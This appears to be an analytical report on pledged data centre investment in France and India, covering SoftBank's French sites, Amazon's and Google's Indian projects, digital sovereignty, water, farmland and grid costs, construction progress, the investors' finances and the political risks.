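Amazon expects to support 3.8 million jobs in India by 2030, one million more than the roughly 2.8 million it says it supported in 2024. The figure covers all of Amazon's businesses. It includes direct jobs (such as warehouse employees), indirect jobs (couriers who work for delivery partners), seasonal jobs (packers hired for the Diwali sales) and induced jobs (shopkeepers' assistants whose jobs depend on what Amazon's workers spend).

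"Supported" is also a weaker claim than "created". A clothing maker that sells through Amazon might otherwise sell through a rival website or a local market, and some of its employees would have had the same jobs. The figure describes how much economic activity passes through or near Amazon, not how much would disappear without it.

Data centres account for very few of the 3.8 million jobs. Amazon's $21 billion for AI and cloud would pay for roughly 0.7 GW of capacity, which would need 210 to 350 operating staff at the French ratios. Indian sites may employ more people because wages are lower, but even three times as many would be about 1,000, or 0.03% of the total. Modi's description of data centres as a major source of work for young people makes sense only if he meant jobs at the companies that will use the computing.

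### Does a server on national soil give a country control?

The French government argues that hosting data centres strengthens national sovereignty. Its digital affairs minister told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that data centres, computing capacity and cloud services had become "infrastructures of sovereignty", comparable to energy and transport. The legal part of this argument is sound. A French court can order the operator of a building in Dunkirk to hand over records or admit an inspector, but it has no such power over a building in Virginia. India's rule that payment data must be stored in the country relies on the same principle.

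France also depends heavily on data centres abroad. More than half of the electricity that French digital services use is consumed in other countries, according to the Groupe de travail numérique sur l'électrification des usages, and the French energy transition agency, ADEME, thinks this could rise to two-thirds on current trends. The Shift Project puts the present share at 60% but argues that hosting more data centres does not guarantee more sovereignty. Depending on its customers, a site in France may serve French users or replace none of the foreign computing they now rely on.

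Foreign law is the harder problem. A Sénat report on public procurement of cloud services warns that the large foreign providers remain subject to laws that apply beyond their home countries' borders. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, US authorities can require an American company to produce data it controls wherever the data is stored, so moving servers to France does not put the data out of their reach if the same company still runs them.

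A foreign government can also interrupt a service. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Latombe and Chatelain note that the company responded by closing the models to all its customers, including Americans. The models became available again on 1 July. A French business would have lost access even if the models had been running in northern France.

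Microsoft has had data centres in India since 2015, but they did not protect Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, from losing Microsoft's services. In July 2025, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara, the American company chose to apply them in India and cut off the refiner's services, including email, although Nayara was operating legally there. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later.

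In *Modi Govt's Push for Data Centres* (2026), Khan argues that the owners of private data centres need closer public scrutiny because the centres now support India's banks, payments, hospitals and government databases. He says governments instead use the word "critical" to justify tax relief and faster approvals. He also asks whether Indian firms will benefit from the infrastructure, which is a fair question because the tax holiday rewards foreign cloud companies.

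### Who holds France's reserved capacity?

The 9% French share of reserved grid capacity, which Breizh-Info takes from the Shift Project, leaves out most of the French companies on the list. It probably goes back to the parliamentary inquiry, which obtained the data from RTE. The inquiry's figures, in megawatts, cover the 14.9 GW reserved by spring 2026:

| Type of developer | French | Other EU | American | Other non-EU |
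|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre specialists | 1,259 | 125 | 1,340 | 1,144 |
| Energy companies | 1,899 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperscalers | 0 | 0 | 1,980 | 0 |
| Property and logistics companies | 3,300 | 310 | 880 | 1,930 |
| International investors | 125 | 50 | 0 | 580 |
| Total | 6,583 | 485 | 4,200 | 3,654 |
| Share | 44% | 3% | 28% | 24% |

The 9% covers only French data centre specialists. The French share is 44% when energy, property and investment companies are included. *Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026) makes a larger error by attributing more than 90% of the reserved power to companies from outside Europe, whose share in the table is 53%.

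The higher French share is still poor evidence of French control, because most of it belongs to companies that will sell or rent their sites to someone else. EDF's sites presumably count as French, but SoftBank is to run the one at Bouchain. DataOne is developing a data centre at Eybens, near Grenoble. It provides the building and its connections, while the customer, Core42 from the United Arab Emirates, owns the chips. DataOne's chief executive told the inquiry that he could suggest that Core42 favour European users but could not insist.

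Latombe and Chatelain expect hyperscalers to take most of the space, because they can sign contracts worth tens of billions of euros. Digital Realty's accounts support this, showing that 60% of its French revenue comes from non-European customers and 45% from hyperscalers. Kloetzli cites a European Commission estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will operate 65% of Europe's data centres by 2028. The estimate probably refers to capacity, since the three companies could hardly run that share of the buildings. On that trend, American companies could run most of the computing in France even if nearly half the sites were French-owned.

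Operators have a partial answer to concerns about American access to data. Coquio told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that his company has no access to the data of the customers who share its buildings. If so, an American order to the building's owner would produce no customer data, and sovereignty depends more on who owns the servers than on who owns the building. This helps SoftBank's case in France, because Japanese ownership of a data centre would not prevent a French cloud from operating there. It also means that nobody can judge how much sovereignty the project brings until SoftBank names its tenants.

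Others reply that critics set an impossible standard. Julien Nocetti, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations whom Kloetzli interviewed, defines digital sovereignty as control over one's most critical dependencies and considers complete national ownership unrealistic. Hiver (2026), in *«On ne sera jamais 100% indépendants»*, calls the sovereignty promised through data centres a mirage, because foreign companies run most of them and the materials come from around the world. Nocetti's definition is more useful because it allows a government to protect hospital records or tax files strictly while letting a foreign laboratory train models nearby, provided that the government doesn't call both arrangements sovereign.

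Companies can currently use the word "sovereign" for almost anything. Bada (2026), in *Orange et Morrison lancent un data center souverain en France*, points out that Orange is relying on an investor from New Zealand for its "sovereign" centres. *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), a report by master's students at EGE, a Paris school of economic intelligence, recommends reserving the term for sites with a European operator, certified data protection and a strategic purpose. Most of the large French pledges would fail at least one of those tests.

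### Fouju: a joint venture with a French partner

The French state invested, through Bpifrance, in the campus planned at Fouju, south-east of Paris, but the Emirati fund MGX controls the company developing it, and MGX's partners hold only minority stakes. The campus covers 70 hectares and is designed for 1.4 GW, according to Marquet (2026), in *D'invisibles à stratégiques, quelles politiques d'aménagement pour les centres de données*.

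That company will prepare the land, permits and grid connection and then sell plots to data centre operators. Khazna, also from the Emirates, will probably operate the first part. Mistral has a reserved share and the École polytechnique has a partnership, but Latombe and Chatelain found no other binding commitment to European users. When they asked Bpifrance why it had joined MGX, it cited, among other reasons, MGX's excellent access to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That makes sense for an investor who needs tenants, but it's hard to reconcile with a policy of reducing dependence on those companies.

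Local objections are mainly about the loss of farmland, which at Fouju amounts to 70 hectares of the village's best soil. The regional environmental authority noted in April 2026 that the soil gives very good yields for all crops. Arnaud Saint-Martin, a member of parliament for the area, told the inquiry that fields of beet and wheat had already gone. Although the loss matters to the village, it is small nationally. At Fouju's density, all 21 GW now reserved in France would occupy about 1,000 hectares, whereas the country builds on roughly 20,000 hectares of open land every year.

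The plans also include 613 backup generators with a combined power of about 4.6 GW, measured as the heat in their fuel. At a typical efficiency of 40%, they would supply about 1.8 GW of electricity, which is what a 1.4 GW site with some spare capacity would need. Latombe and Chatelain compare the 4.6 GW with the 4 GW total for EDF's fossil-fuelled plants in mainland France, which is misleading because EDF's figure measures electricity produced.

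The generators would still be a nuisance. Operators have to test them regularly, which produces noise and exhaust, and a long power cut could leave hundreds of them running at once. This happened on a smaller scale in November 2020, when a data centre at Les Ulis, also near Paris, ran on its generators for 270 hours.

The site's 680 chillers would contain 514 tonnes of a refrigerant that is a PFAS, a type of very persistent chemical. About 15 tonnes would escape into the air each year at the expected leakage rate of 3%. The environmental authority wants the developer to assess the health risk. Manufacturers use this refrigerant because it warms the climate far less than older ones do, and chillers of this kind save water, so avoiding PFAS could increase warming or water use.

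Latombe and Chatelain also mention a satellite study that found that temperatures around data centres were 2°C higher on average, with an effect detectable up to 10 kilometres away. One study isn't enough to establish how much of the warming comes from the servers and how much from replacing fields with roofs and tarmac.

The developers responded mainly by holding a public consultation, which Marquet describes as voluntary, from 12 October to 23 November 2025. Officials can point out that Fouju fits the region's development plan for 2040 and RTE's plans for shared grid connections. Marquet still considers French policy good at attracting projects but weak on planning where they should go, and he thinks the government has not dealt with the democratic questions that sites of this size raise.

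### Water

French data centres accounted for 0.0023% of the country's water withdrawals in 2023, according to France Datacenter. France withdraws about 30 billion cubic metres a year, so this is roughly 700,000 cubic metres. The true amount is probably higher, because the telecoms regulator, Arcep, collects consumption data from only 160 of the country's 352 sites.

EGE reports that the sites Arcep follows use an average of 0.21 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing. At that rate, SoftBank's first phase would need about 3.5 to 4 million cubic metres a year, more than five times the industry's national total for 2023. That is a negligible share of French withdrawals, but it equals the household use of some 70,000 people, and it would all have to come from three places. The Le Bosquel site alone would use as much as a town of more than 20,000 people. SoftBank could avoid nearly all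 of this water use by choosing cooling that doesn't evaporate water.

Indian estimates are much higher. Khan cites an assessment by the Council on Energy, Environment and Water, a research institute in New Delhi, that Indian data centres consumed about 150 billion litres of water in 2025 and will use more than twice as much by 2030. According to the same assessment, installed capacity was 1.5 GW in mid-2025.

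The figures of 150 billion litres and 1.5 GW are hard to reconcile. Even if all 1.5 GW had run at full power all year, it would have used about 13 TWh, so the water use would be more than 11 litres per kilowatt-hour. Evaporating a litre of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a data centre cooled entirely by evaporation needs only about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, plus some for flushing the system. Water used by power stations could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The 150 billion litres is therefore not a reliable measure of how much water data centres draw from local supplies.

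Even the lower rate would be a serious demand on water in a dry district. A 1 GW site that relied wholly on evaporation would use about 30 million litres a day, enough for 225,000 people at India's planning standard of 135 litres each. Khan wants the law to require efficient cooling, recycled wastewater and public reporting. He also wants officials to assess all the sites in a region together, because reviews of individual projects can miss their combined effect on one reservoir.

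### Who pays for the power lines?

Latombe and Chatelain think that a data centre can still benefit other French electricity users, who share the cost of strengthening the grid, because it pays grid charges for decades. They say this requires the site to pay those charges in full and to need no more new lines than the charges can cover the cost of.

A 1 GW site paying €3 to €10 per MWh would contribute €22 million to €74 million a year. If RTE financed new lines over 40 years at 5%, those payments would support about €0.4 billion to €1.3 billion of investment, with nothing left for the existing grid. A campus beside a strong line, such as one at a former power station, could easily cover the grid investment it needs. A campus that needed long new lines might not, and households would then pay part of the bill. Their share would be smaller if the Assemblée nationale adopts the Senate's proposed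 charge on early connections.

Other industries may have to wait for grid connections. Data centres and factories already compete for grid capacity around Paris, in Lorraine and between Valenciennes and Maubeuge, according to Latombe and Chatelain. Bouchain and Escaudain, where SoftBank and Data4 plan to build, are both close to Valenciennes. A steelworks that wants to replace coal or gas with electricity may find a data centre ahead of it in the queue. A 2023 law lets regional officials reorder the queue, but it does not allow them to move a factory ahead of a data centre. Losing the jobs in such a factory would far outweigh gaining the few that a data centre provides.

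In India, the transmission lines and clean power that Google and Adani plan for Visakhapatnam should reduce what other customers have to pay. The saving depends on who pays to strengthen the state network beyond those lines, and on the electricity concessions in the state's package.

### Visakhapatnam

Google's project uses 194 hectares for 1 GW, nearly four times as much land per gigawatt as Fouju. Officials are taking back plots from small farmers. Compensation can replace the lost income, but families who have lived by farming may struggle to find other work, and a data centre offers few jobs they could take.

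State officials have projected about 188,000 direct and indirect jobs a year from the project. At the French ratios, 300 to 500 people could run a 1 GW site. Even allowing generously for guards, cleaners and technicians, almost all the projected jobs would have to come from construction, suppliers and the technology companies that officials hope will follow Google to the city. Hyderabad shows that a state can attract such companies, but they came for its engineers and offices, and software firms don't need to be near the servers they use.

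The Human Rights Forum, a civil liberties group active in Andhra Pradesh, has objected to the project's demand for water and electricity. The state government responds mainly by pointing to the expected investment and jobs. Without a public hearing, objectors have to rely on protests, the press and the courts. Unlike SoftBank at Le Bosquel, Google doesn't have to answer them in a formal procedure.

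### Organised opposition

Opponents in France have contested about twenty projects, mostly around Paris, Marseille and Grenoble, according to EGE. They object to the use of electricity, water and farmland, to noise, heat and light, and to secrecy. In nearly every dispute, they also complain that the site will provide few jobs for the resources it uses.

Some of the cases concern procedure. At Wissous, near Paris, CyrusOne, which hosts Amazon's servers, plans a project of more than 100 MW. Opponents accuse it of splitting the project into stages of 19.8 and 49.5 MW to stay below the 50 MW threshold for an environmental impact study. If a court agreed, other developers that build in stages would have to assess the impact of the whole project at the start. That would help residents, who now learn the full size of some sites only after the first buildings are up.

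In February 2026, opponents went to court against a data centre that SoftBank's partner Sesterce planned at Alixan, in the Drôme in south-eastern France. EGE reports that the company has since entered receivership. If the receivership covers the whole group and not just the company behind that site, SoftBank may need another partner at Le Bosquel.

Until recently most of these campaigns were local. La Lettre's *La fronde anti-data centers s'organise en France* (2026) reported that in September 2026 associations and campaign groups were trying to coordinate nationally, with SoftBank's project as their symbolic target. They were starting late, since the industry's lobby had already gained a strong position. SoftBank is an obvious target because of its size, even though northern France has seen fewer disputes than Paris or Marseille.

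Several associations and members of parliament want a two-year moratorium on new data centres. Kloetzli reports that some on the left would limit it to "non-sovereign" ones, which would require a legal definition that nobody has agreed on. A rule based on the developer's nationality would block SoftBank even if it rented Le Bosquel to Mistral, but would allow a French developer to build for an Emirati customer. A rule based on the user would be closer to the aim, but many developers don't know who their users will be when they apply for permits.

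EGE rejects a moratorium but agrees with its supporters that public debate has been lacking. It particularly criticises the status of major national interest, which speeds up a project by taking away the mayor's control over the permit, a source of leverage. It proposes a compulsory agreement between the state, the municipality and the operator, with measurable commitments on local jobs, waste heat and published consumption. According to the students' survey, projects that involved local councils early, reused industrial land and supplied heat to nearby buildings have met much less resistance. SoftBank could still offer all of this at Bouchain, which is on old industrial land. At Le Bosquel, it has until the end of the consultation to show residents what they would gain from hosting a gigawatt of servers.

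## How much of the pledged capacity is being built?

Very little of the pledged capacity was under construction in early December 2026. Investors at the June summit pledged about 10 GW of data centres in France, and the only large one known to be close to opening is Nebius's 240 MW site at Béthune. SoftBank is still planning all three of its sites in northern France. Developers in India were building about 320 MW in June, less than 4% of the total capacity they were planning or building, although that count may leave out two of the biggest projects.

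### Where the main projects stand

The table uses four stages: announced, permitted (the developer has the approvals it needs to start building), under construction, and in service. Clearing and levelling the land doesn't count as construction here, because a developer can still pull out at that point without losing much.

| Project | Capacity | Stage | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, Dunkirk | about 1.7 GW | announced | perhaps fast-track status in November |
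| SoftBank, Le Bosquel | 1 GW | announced | public consultation |
| SoftBank, Bouchain | 0.4 GW | announced | studies before a final lease |
| MGX and partners, Fouju | 1.4 GW | announced | groundwork, meetings with residents |
| Data4, Escaudain | 0.7 GW | announced | launch confirmed |
| Gauriaguet, near Bordeaux | 0.4 GW | announced | early planning |
| Microsoft, Alsace | not stated | announced | prefect's decision pending |
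| Nebius, Béthune | 0.24 GW | under construction | opening planned for the end of 2026 |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | about 1 GW | announced | state approval, land allotted |
| Reliance, Jamnagar | 0.12 GW at first | under construction | opening planned for late 2026 |
| Amazon, Mumbai and Hyderabad | not stated | in service | expansion of both clusters |

No projects are at the permitted stage. Developers usually start building as soon as they have permits and power, so few large projects stay at that stage for long. Google's project may already have passed through it.

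According to *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d'euros pour son data center* (Mestayer, 2026), Nebius was raising another €250 million for its Béthune data centre in October. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so the company must have started well before it appeared on the summit's list in June. The opening will almost certainly cover only part of the €8 billion project, since most of that money is for servers, which Nebius can install in stages.

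The €50 billion campus at Fouju is moving at the more usual pace. Sixteen months after the investors' announcement in Paris, planners were still holding meetings to inform the village's 650 residents, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. Some fields had been cleared by then, but that is a small part of the project.

Reliance's entry is based on a February 2026 statement by its chairman, Mukesh Ambani. He said the company had begun building a multi-gigawatt site at Jamnagar, in Gujarat, and would open more than 120 MW, a small part of the planned total, in the second half of the year.

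Developers are still announcing new projects, and a single one can transform a regional forecast years before construction begins. Loupia (2026) reports in *Un seul data center girondin pèserait 92 % de la puissance du Sud-Ouest* that the 400 MW project at Gauriaguet would account for 92% of data centre power in south-west France, citing a map that the association Data for Good put online on 3 December. If so, all the other data centres in the area come to about 35 MW.

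### How much is running today?

France had 714 MW of installed capacity in 2024, up 21%, or about 125 MW, in a year, according to France Datacenter. If capacity has kept growing by at least 125 MW and at most 21% a year, France will end 2026 with between 0.95 and 1.05 GW.

The trade association doesn't say whether its 714 MW covers whole sites or only computing equipment, but electricity use gives an indication. SDES recorded 4.3 TWh of use in 2024, an average draw of about 490 MW. If the 714 MW covers whole sites, they ran at 69% of capacity, which is high for an industry that had just opened so much new space. If it covers only computing equipment, the sites could draw about 1 GW in total and ran at roughly half of that, which seems more likely. France's whole-site capacity would then be about 1 GW, somewhat closer to SoftBank's 3.1 GW than the 714 MW figure suggests.

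Electricity use also grew much more slowly than capacity, by 7% in 2024 and by 31% over the six years from 2018. New buildings take time to fill. A fifth of the sites use three-quarters of the electricity, so opening a few large sites could quickly change the national figure.

India's official count of data centre capacity was 1.57 GW in August 2026, up from about 375 MW in 2020, according to IANS's *India's data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026). IANS's *India's data centre capacity set for 5-fold surge by 2030* (2026) reports that the rating agency Crisil expects capacity to grow fivefold to about 7.5 GW by March 2030. That forecast implies a starting base of about 1.5 GW, close to the official count.

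Property consultants differ a little more:

| Consultant | Capacity in mid-2026 | Added in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JLL | 1.6 GW | 85 MW |
| Knight Frank | 1.6 GW | not stated |
| CBRE | about 1.8 GW | about 130 MW |

CBRE's capacity figure is derived from its forecast, reported in IANS's *India's likely to add 200 MW data centre capacity in H2* (2026), that India will have 2 GW by the end of the year after more than 200 MW opens in the second half. IANS's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026) reports JLL's figures alongside a vacancy rate of 2.8% and a total for new lettings. Vacancy and lettings measure the rental market, so the counts probably cover colocation and miss much of the capacity that Amazon and Microsoft run in their own buildings. India's total is therefore likely to be higher.

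On these counts India has about twice France's capacity, but only about a tenth as much per person. The low vacancy rate is a better sign for Indian developers than total capacity. Customers in India took up 101 MW in the first half of 2026, more than the industry added, and many had committed to the space in advance. SoftBank has yet to find such customers for its French sites.

### What is in the Indian pipeline?

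Knight Frank's June figures are the most useful because they separate the stages. India had 0.32 GW under construction, 2.92 GW committed and 5.41 GW in early development, according to IANS's *India's data centre pipeline reaches 8.33 GW driven by AI adoption* (2026). The 8.33 GW "pipeline" is the sum of the last two and excludes capacity under construction. Nearly two-thirds of it is in early development, which Knight Frank treats as a sign of confidence but which equally suggests that this share is still easy to cancel.

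Voltgrid News' *India Data Center Pipeline Rises 14.3% to 80 Facilities, Mumbai 42.5%* (2026) reported that the consultancy counted 80 facilities in the pipeline by the third quarter, up from 70 in 2025. The number above 100 MW rose from 15 to 27, so those sites alone must total at least 2.7 GW. Mumbai and Hyderabad have 23 of the 27. Projects above 50 MW make up 44 of the 80 facilities, or 55%. Their share of planned capacity must be far higher, although IANS's *India's data centre pipeline shifts towards larger facilities* (2026) reported it as 55%.

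The 80 facilities are all in seven cities: Mumbai, Hyderabad, Chennai, Pune, Bengaluru, New Delhi and Kolkata. Google's site at Visakhapatnam and Reliance's at Jamnagar are not on the list, and the June figures probably exclude them too. Adding Reliance's first 120 MW would raise the capacity under construction to about 0.44 GW, still only slightly more than India is opening in 2026.

That makes the forecasts for 2030 look ambitious. Crisil's requires 1.5 GW a year for four years, four to five times the 2026 rate on CBRE's figures. Yet Crisil expects independent operators to add only 1.1 to 1.3 GW by March 2028, which would leave nearly 5 GW for the following two years unless hyperscalers open much more of their own capacity before then. JLL expects hyperscalers to build 1.4 GW for themselves by 2029. The forecasts could still be met, since sites that open in 2029 don't need to be under construction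 yet, but developers would have to start building several gigawatts within about two years.

The forecasts also differ widely on cost per gigawatt. Crisil expects investment of more than 3 trillion rupees for 6 GW, or about €4.8 billion per gigawatt, while JLL expects $110 billion for 4.4 GW, or about €21.5 billion per gigawatt. JLL must be including servers and Crisil leaving them out. Many of the French pledges differ in the same way.

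### What became of the €109 billion announced in Paris?

MGX and Brookfield pledged almost two-thirds of the money announced at the AI summit of February 2025, if MGX's campus is counted at its full €50 billion. Brookfield pledged €20 billion. Twenty-two months later, neither has opened a new data centre as a result of these pledges. MGX's campus is at the groundwork stage, and Brookfield's company Data4 has confirmed the launch of its project at Escaudain.

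It was also odd to count the €50 billion for Fouju as investment by MGX and its partners. That is about €36 billion per gigawatt, a figure that must include servers, but the joint venture plans to prepare the land and sell plots to operators. Most of the money would therefore come from companies that had not yet agreed to buy anything when Macron announced the total.

Smaller projects have moved faster. In March 2026, Mistral borrowed $830 million for a 44 MW data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, which it planned to open within months. Digital Realty is building in Marseille, where it already has customers. Together, these projects amount to only a few billion euros.

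It is too early to call the February pledges a failure, since less than two years have passed and a grid connection alone can take longer than that. But France would have to build far faster to fulfil them. Even counting the cost of AI servers, spending €109 billion would take more than 30 years at the rate France added capacity in 2024. Chang reported in June that officials and investors were warning of delays from the grid and permits.

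India has a similar gap between pledges and construction. CBRE counts $173 billion of investment commitments since 2021, including $38 billion from the first half of 2026. India has added about 1.2 GW of data centre capacity since 2020. Even if all of that capacity were filled with AI servers, it would have cost about $36 billion, a fifth of the commitments. The real share is lower because most of the equipment is ordinary cloud servers, which cost less.

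### Has Amazon kept its earlier promises in India?

As far as outsiders can tell, Amazon has built what it said it would. In 2020 it said the Hyderabad cluster would open by mid-2022, and it opened the cluster in November 2022. It then expanded its plans several times. In May 2023 its cloud division promised to invest $12.7 billion in Indian data centres by 2030.

Amazon's later pledges may include some of the money in that promise. If the $12.7 billion were spread evenly over the eight years from 2023 to 2030, $7.9 billion would be left for 2026 to 2030. The $35 billion pledge of December 2025 included about $8 billion for AI and cloud. The match could be a coincidence, but the simplest explanation is that Amazon counted its existing cloud plan in the new pledge. The $13 billion it added in June 2026 does appear to be new.

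Amazon's totals for the whole company are harder to check because it has changed what it counts. In June 2023 Jassy said Amazon had invested $11 billion in India and would reach $26 billion by 2030. By the end of 2025 it claimed about $40 billion since 2010. If both totals counted the same things, Amazon would have spent $29 billion in two and a half years, faster than it now plans to spend. But the later total includes employees' pay, which explains much of the difference. The totals therefore don't show whether Amazon has already met its 2030 target.

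### Can SoftBank pay?

SoftBank Group lost 1.115 trillion yen ($7.02 billion) in the three months to September 2026, its first quarterly loss in nearly two years (Morningstar, 2026, *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss*). It made a profit of 2.5 trillion yen in the same quarter of 2025 (Kageyama, 2026, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*). SoftBank's results swing with the value of the companies it owns, so one quarterly loss is weak evidence about its ability to build.

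More than half the loss, 597.2 billion yen, is more worrying because it came from SoftBank ordering generating equipment for its American data centres and then changing its plans. Of that, 457 billion was advance payments it couldn't get back and 140.2 billion came from changing or settling contracts, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026). Yoshimitsu Goto, the finance chief, said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment and now had to reassess whether it was the best choice.

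SoftBank is unlikely to repeat this mistake in France, where it will buy power from the grid and doesn't need turbines. But the mistake shows that the company commits money before it knows what it needs and will abandon a plan even when that costs billions. It would lose much less by pulling out of France now, since it hasn't started building there and its pledge carries no penalty. Its losses would mainly be to landowners and to RTE, which requires a deposit on accelerated connections.

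SoftBank has enough cash for now. It held 5.36 trillion yen (about $34 billion) on 31 March 2026, according to SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026). That includes the cash of subsidiaries such as its Japanese telecoms business, which the parent can't freely spend in Dunkirk. A narrower measure, probably for the parent company and its investment arms, fell from 3.5 to 2.3 trillion yen (about $14.5 billion) between April and June as SoftBank repaid bonds and made investments, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary*.

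The first French phase would cost $52 billion. Lenders often finance 70% to 80% of a data centre that has a signed tenant. At 75%, SoftBank and its partners would need to contribute $13 billion, or $2.6 billion a year for five years. That is less than SoftBank has just lost on power equipment, so it can afford the French programme if it finds tenants. Without tenants, lenders would offer far less, and SoftBank almost certainly couldn't make up the difference while also paying for its American projects.

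SoftBank has other commitments to fund before Dunkirk. In March 2026 it took out a $40 billion bridge loan, mainly to pay for its stake in OpenAI. It has to replace this short-term debt with longer-term borrowing or pay it off by selling assets. Lenders will also prefer the Ohio campus, which OpenAI has leased in full, to Dunkirk.

SoftBank made its French pledge close to the June peak in its share price. By November its shares had lost more than half their value, which makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. SoftBank also borrows against its holdings in other companies, several of which have also lost value. Goto said in November that this was not the time to invest aggressively. He was speaking of the whole group, but a programme with no tenants or permits is the easiest kind to slow down. The second phase, worth up to €30 billion, has no sites and looks particularly doubtful.

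### Can Amazon?

Amazon does not need a lender or tenant to approve its Indian programme before going ahead. It plans to spend $9.6 billion a year there, which is 7% of the $139.5 billion of cash its business generated in 2025. AI and cloud account for $4.2 billion of the planned annual spending, or 3% of that cash.

Amazon has less to spare than those figures suggest. After buying property and equipment, it had $11.2 billion of its 2025 cash left, and it has since increased its spending on AI. If it needed to save money, it could delay part of the Indian expansion without outsiders noticing, because it has not published a capacity target or a yearly budget. A delay is more likely than cancellation, because Amazon needs the buildings for existing customers and, Voltgrid News reports, also plans to spend $7 billion on renewable power in India by 2030.

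### What happens after Macron?

Macron can't stand in the April 2027 presidential election, because the French constitution allows only two consecutive terms. He recruited SoftBank personally, and many of the decisions on its sites will fall to his successor. If Le Bosquel is on the accelerated timetable, its building permit is due by about October 2027, five months after the new president takes office.

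Several candidates, from the Greens to the National Rally, want to give European companies preferential access to electricity. They have not settled whether the rule would depend on who owns a data centre or who uses it. A rule based on ownership would hurt SoftBank. A candidate from Macron's camp would probably leave the present policy mostly unchanged.

The two-year moratorium that some on the left want would do more damage. If it began in mid-2027 and covered projects without permits, SoftBank could not start building at Le Bosquel before mid-2029. With two years of construction, it would finish in mid-2031 at the earliest, and any further delay would make the company miss its deadline for the first phase.

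The National Rally poses a different risk. It supports nuclear power and does not object in principle to large electricity users, but it has long campaigned against new wind farms. France needs new wind and solar plants to keep its electricity surplus into the 2030s. A National Rally president could therefore welcome data centres but leave them competing with homes and factories for power.

A new government could not easily stop every project. Grid agreements bind RTE, and cancelling a permit already in force would expose the state to claims for compensation. The government would have far more freedom over sites without permits, and parliament can change the electricity tax relief in any annual budget. The election therefore poses little risk to Nebius but considerable risk to SoftBank.

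### Which Indian governments matter?

Investors in India depend more on state governments than on the next national election, due in 2029. Andhra Pradesh also holds its state election in 2029, partway through Google's five-year plan and long before the state will have finished paying the incentives it promised.

The state has a poor record of continuity between governments. When Y. S. Jagan Mohan Reddy replaced Naidu as chief minister in 2019, his government tried to cut the prices in wind and solar contracts signed under Naidu. Developers went to court, and in 2022 the state's high court ruled that they were entitled to the original prices. By then they had waited almost three years for full payment.

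Google's project is safer than that history suggests, because both parties want credit for it. Reddy, now in opposition, says his government laid the groundwork by bringing an Adani data centre to Visakhapatnam in 2023. If he returned to power, he could try to renegotiate the concessions, especially if the promised jobs hadn't appeared, but he would have little reason to stop construction.

The Congress party, the main national opposition, objects more to the size of the incentives than to the data centres themselves. In October 2025, Priyank Kharge, the technology minister of Congress-run Karnataka, attacked the package for Google as too generous. But Telangana, which Congress also governs, had signed an agreement with Amazon in January 2025 for 600 billion rupees (about €5.7 billion) of data centre investment around Hyderabad. A change of government in Delhi would probably not threaten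 the expansion of data centres.

The national tax exemption is at greater risk because India is due to hold four general elections before it ends in 2047, and Parliament could shorten it at any time. In 2012, after the British telecoms company Vodafone won a tax case in the Supreme Court, India changed its law to tax past deals, and it did not drop that claim until 2021. No large party is campaigning to end the data centre exemption, but investors cannot rely on a 21-year promise as they would on a contract.

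## Where do France and India stand in a race led by the United States and China?

If SoftBank and Amazon keep all their promises, their yearly spending on data centres in France and India will equal about 24 days of Amazon's worldwide capital expenditure. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Most of that is for data centres, though it also includes warehouses.

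| Planned spending | Per year | Compared with Amazon's worldwide total |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, AI and cloud in India | $4.2 billion | 2% |
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft in India | $11.6 billion | 5% |
| SoftBank's first French phase, without servers | $10.4 billion | 5% |
| SoftBank's first French phase, with servers | about $23 billion | 11% |

The last row is the fairest for France, because Amazon's total includes chips. That row assumes tenants will buy the $64 billion of servers the first phase needs, but none has yet agreed to.

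Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend a combined total of up to $740 billion this year, according to Fortune. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion. Chinese companies spend far less than American ones, but still a lot by French or Indian standards. In February 2025, Alibaba alone promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI over three years, or nearly $18 billion a year.

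Part of the gap reflects the size of the American economy. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. SoftBank's first phase alone, including servers, would cost about 0.7% of French GDP a year, half the American share. The three hyperscalers' plans come to about 0.3% of India's GDP, and Adani and Reliance could raise that considerably if they carry out their own programmes.

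### How much of the world's AI computing do they have?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity acquired since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The rest of the world, including France and India, shares the remaining 18%. To compare different chips, the estimate converts them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of computing.

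The American share is still rising. It reached 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to Ho (2026) in the Taiwanese news outlet SunMedia. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weak.

France probably has less than 1% of the world's AI computing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a scenario for European AI policy, puts Europe's share at 5%, and France accounts for about an eighth of Europe's economy. India's share is harder to estimate. Its data centres can draw about twice as much power as France's, but most of their servers do ordinary cloud work, so its share is unlikely to be much above 1%.

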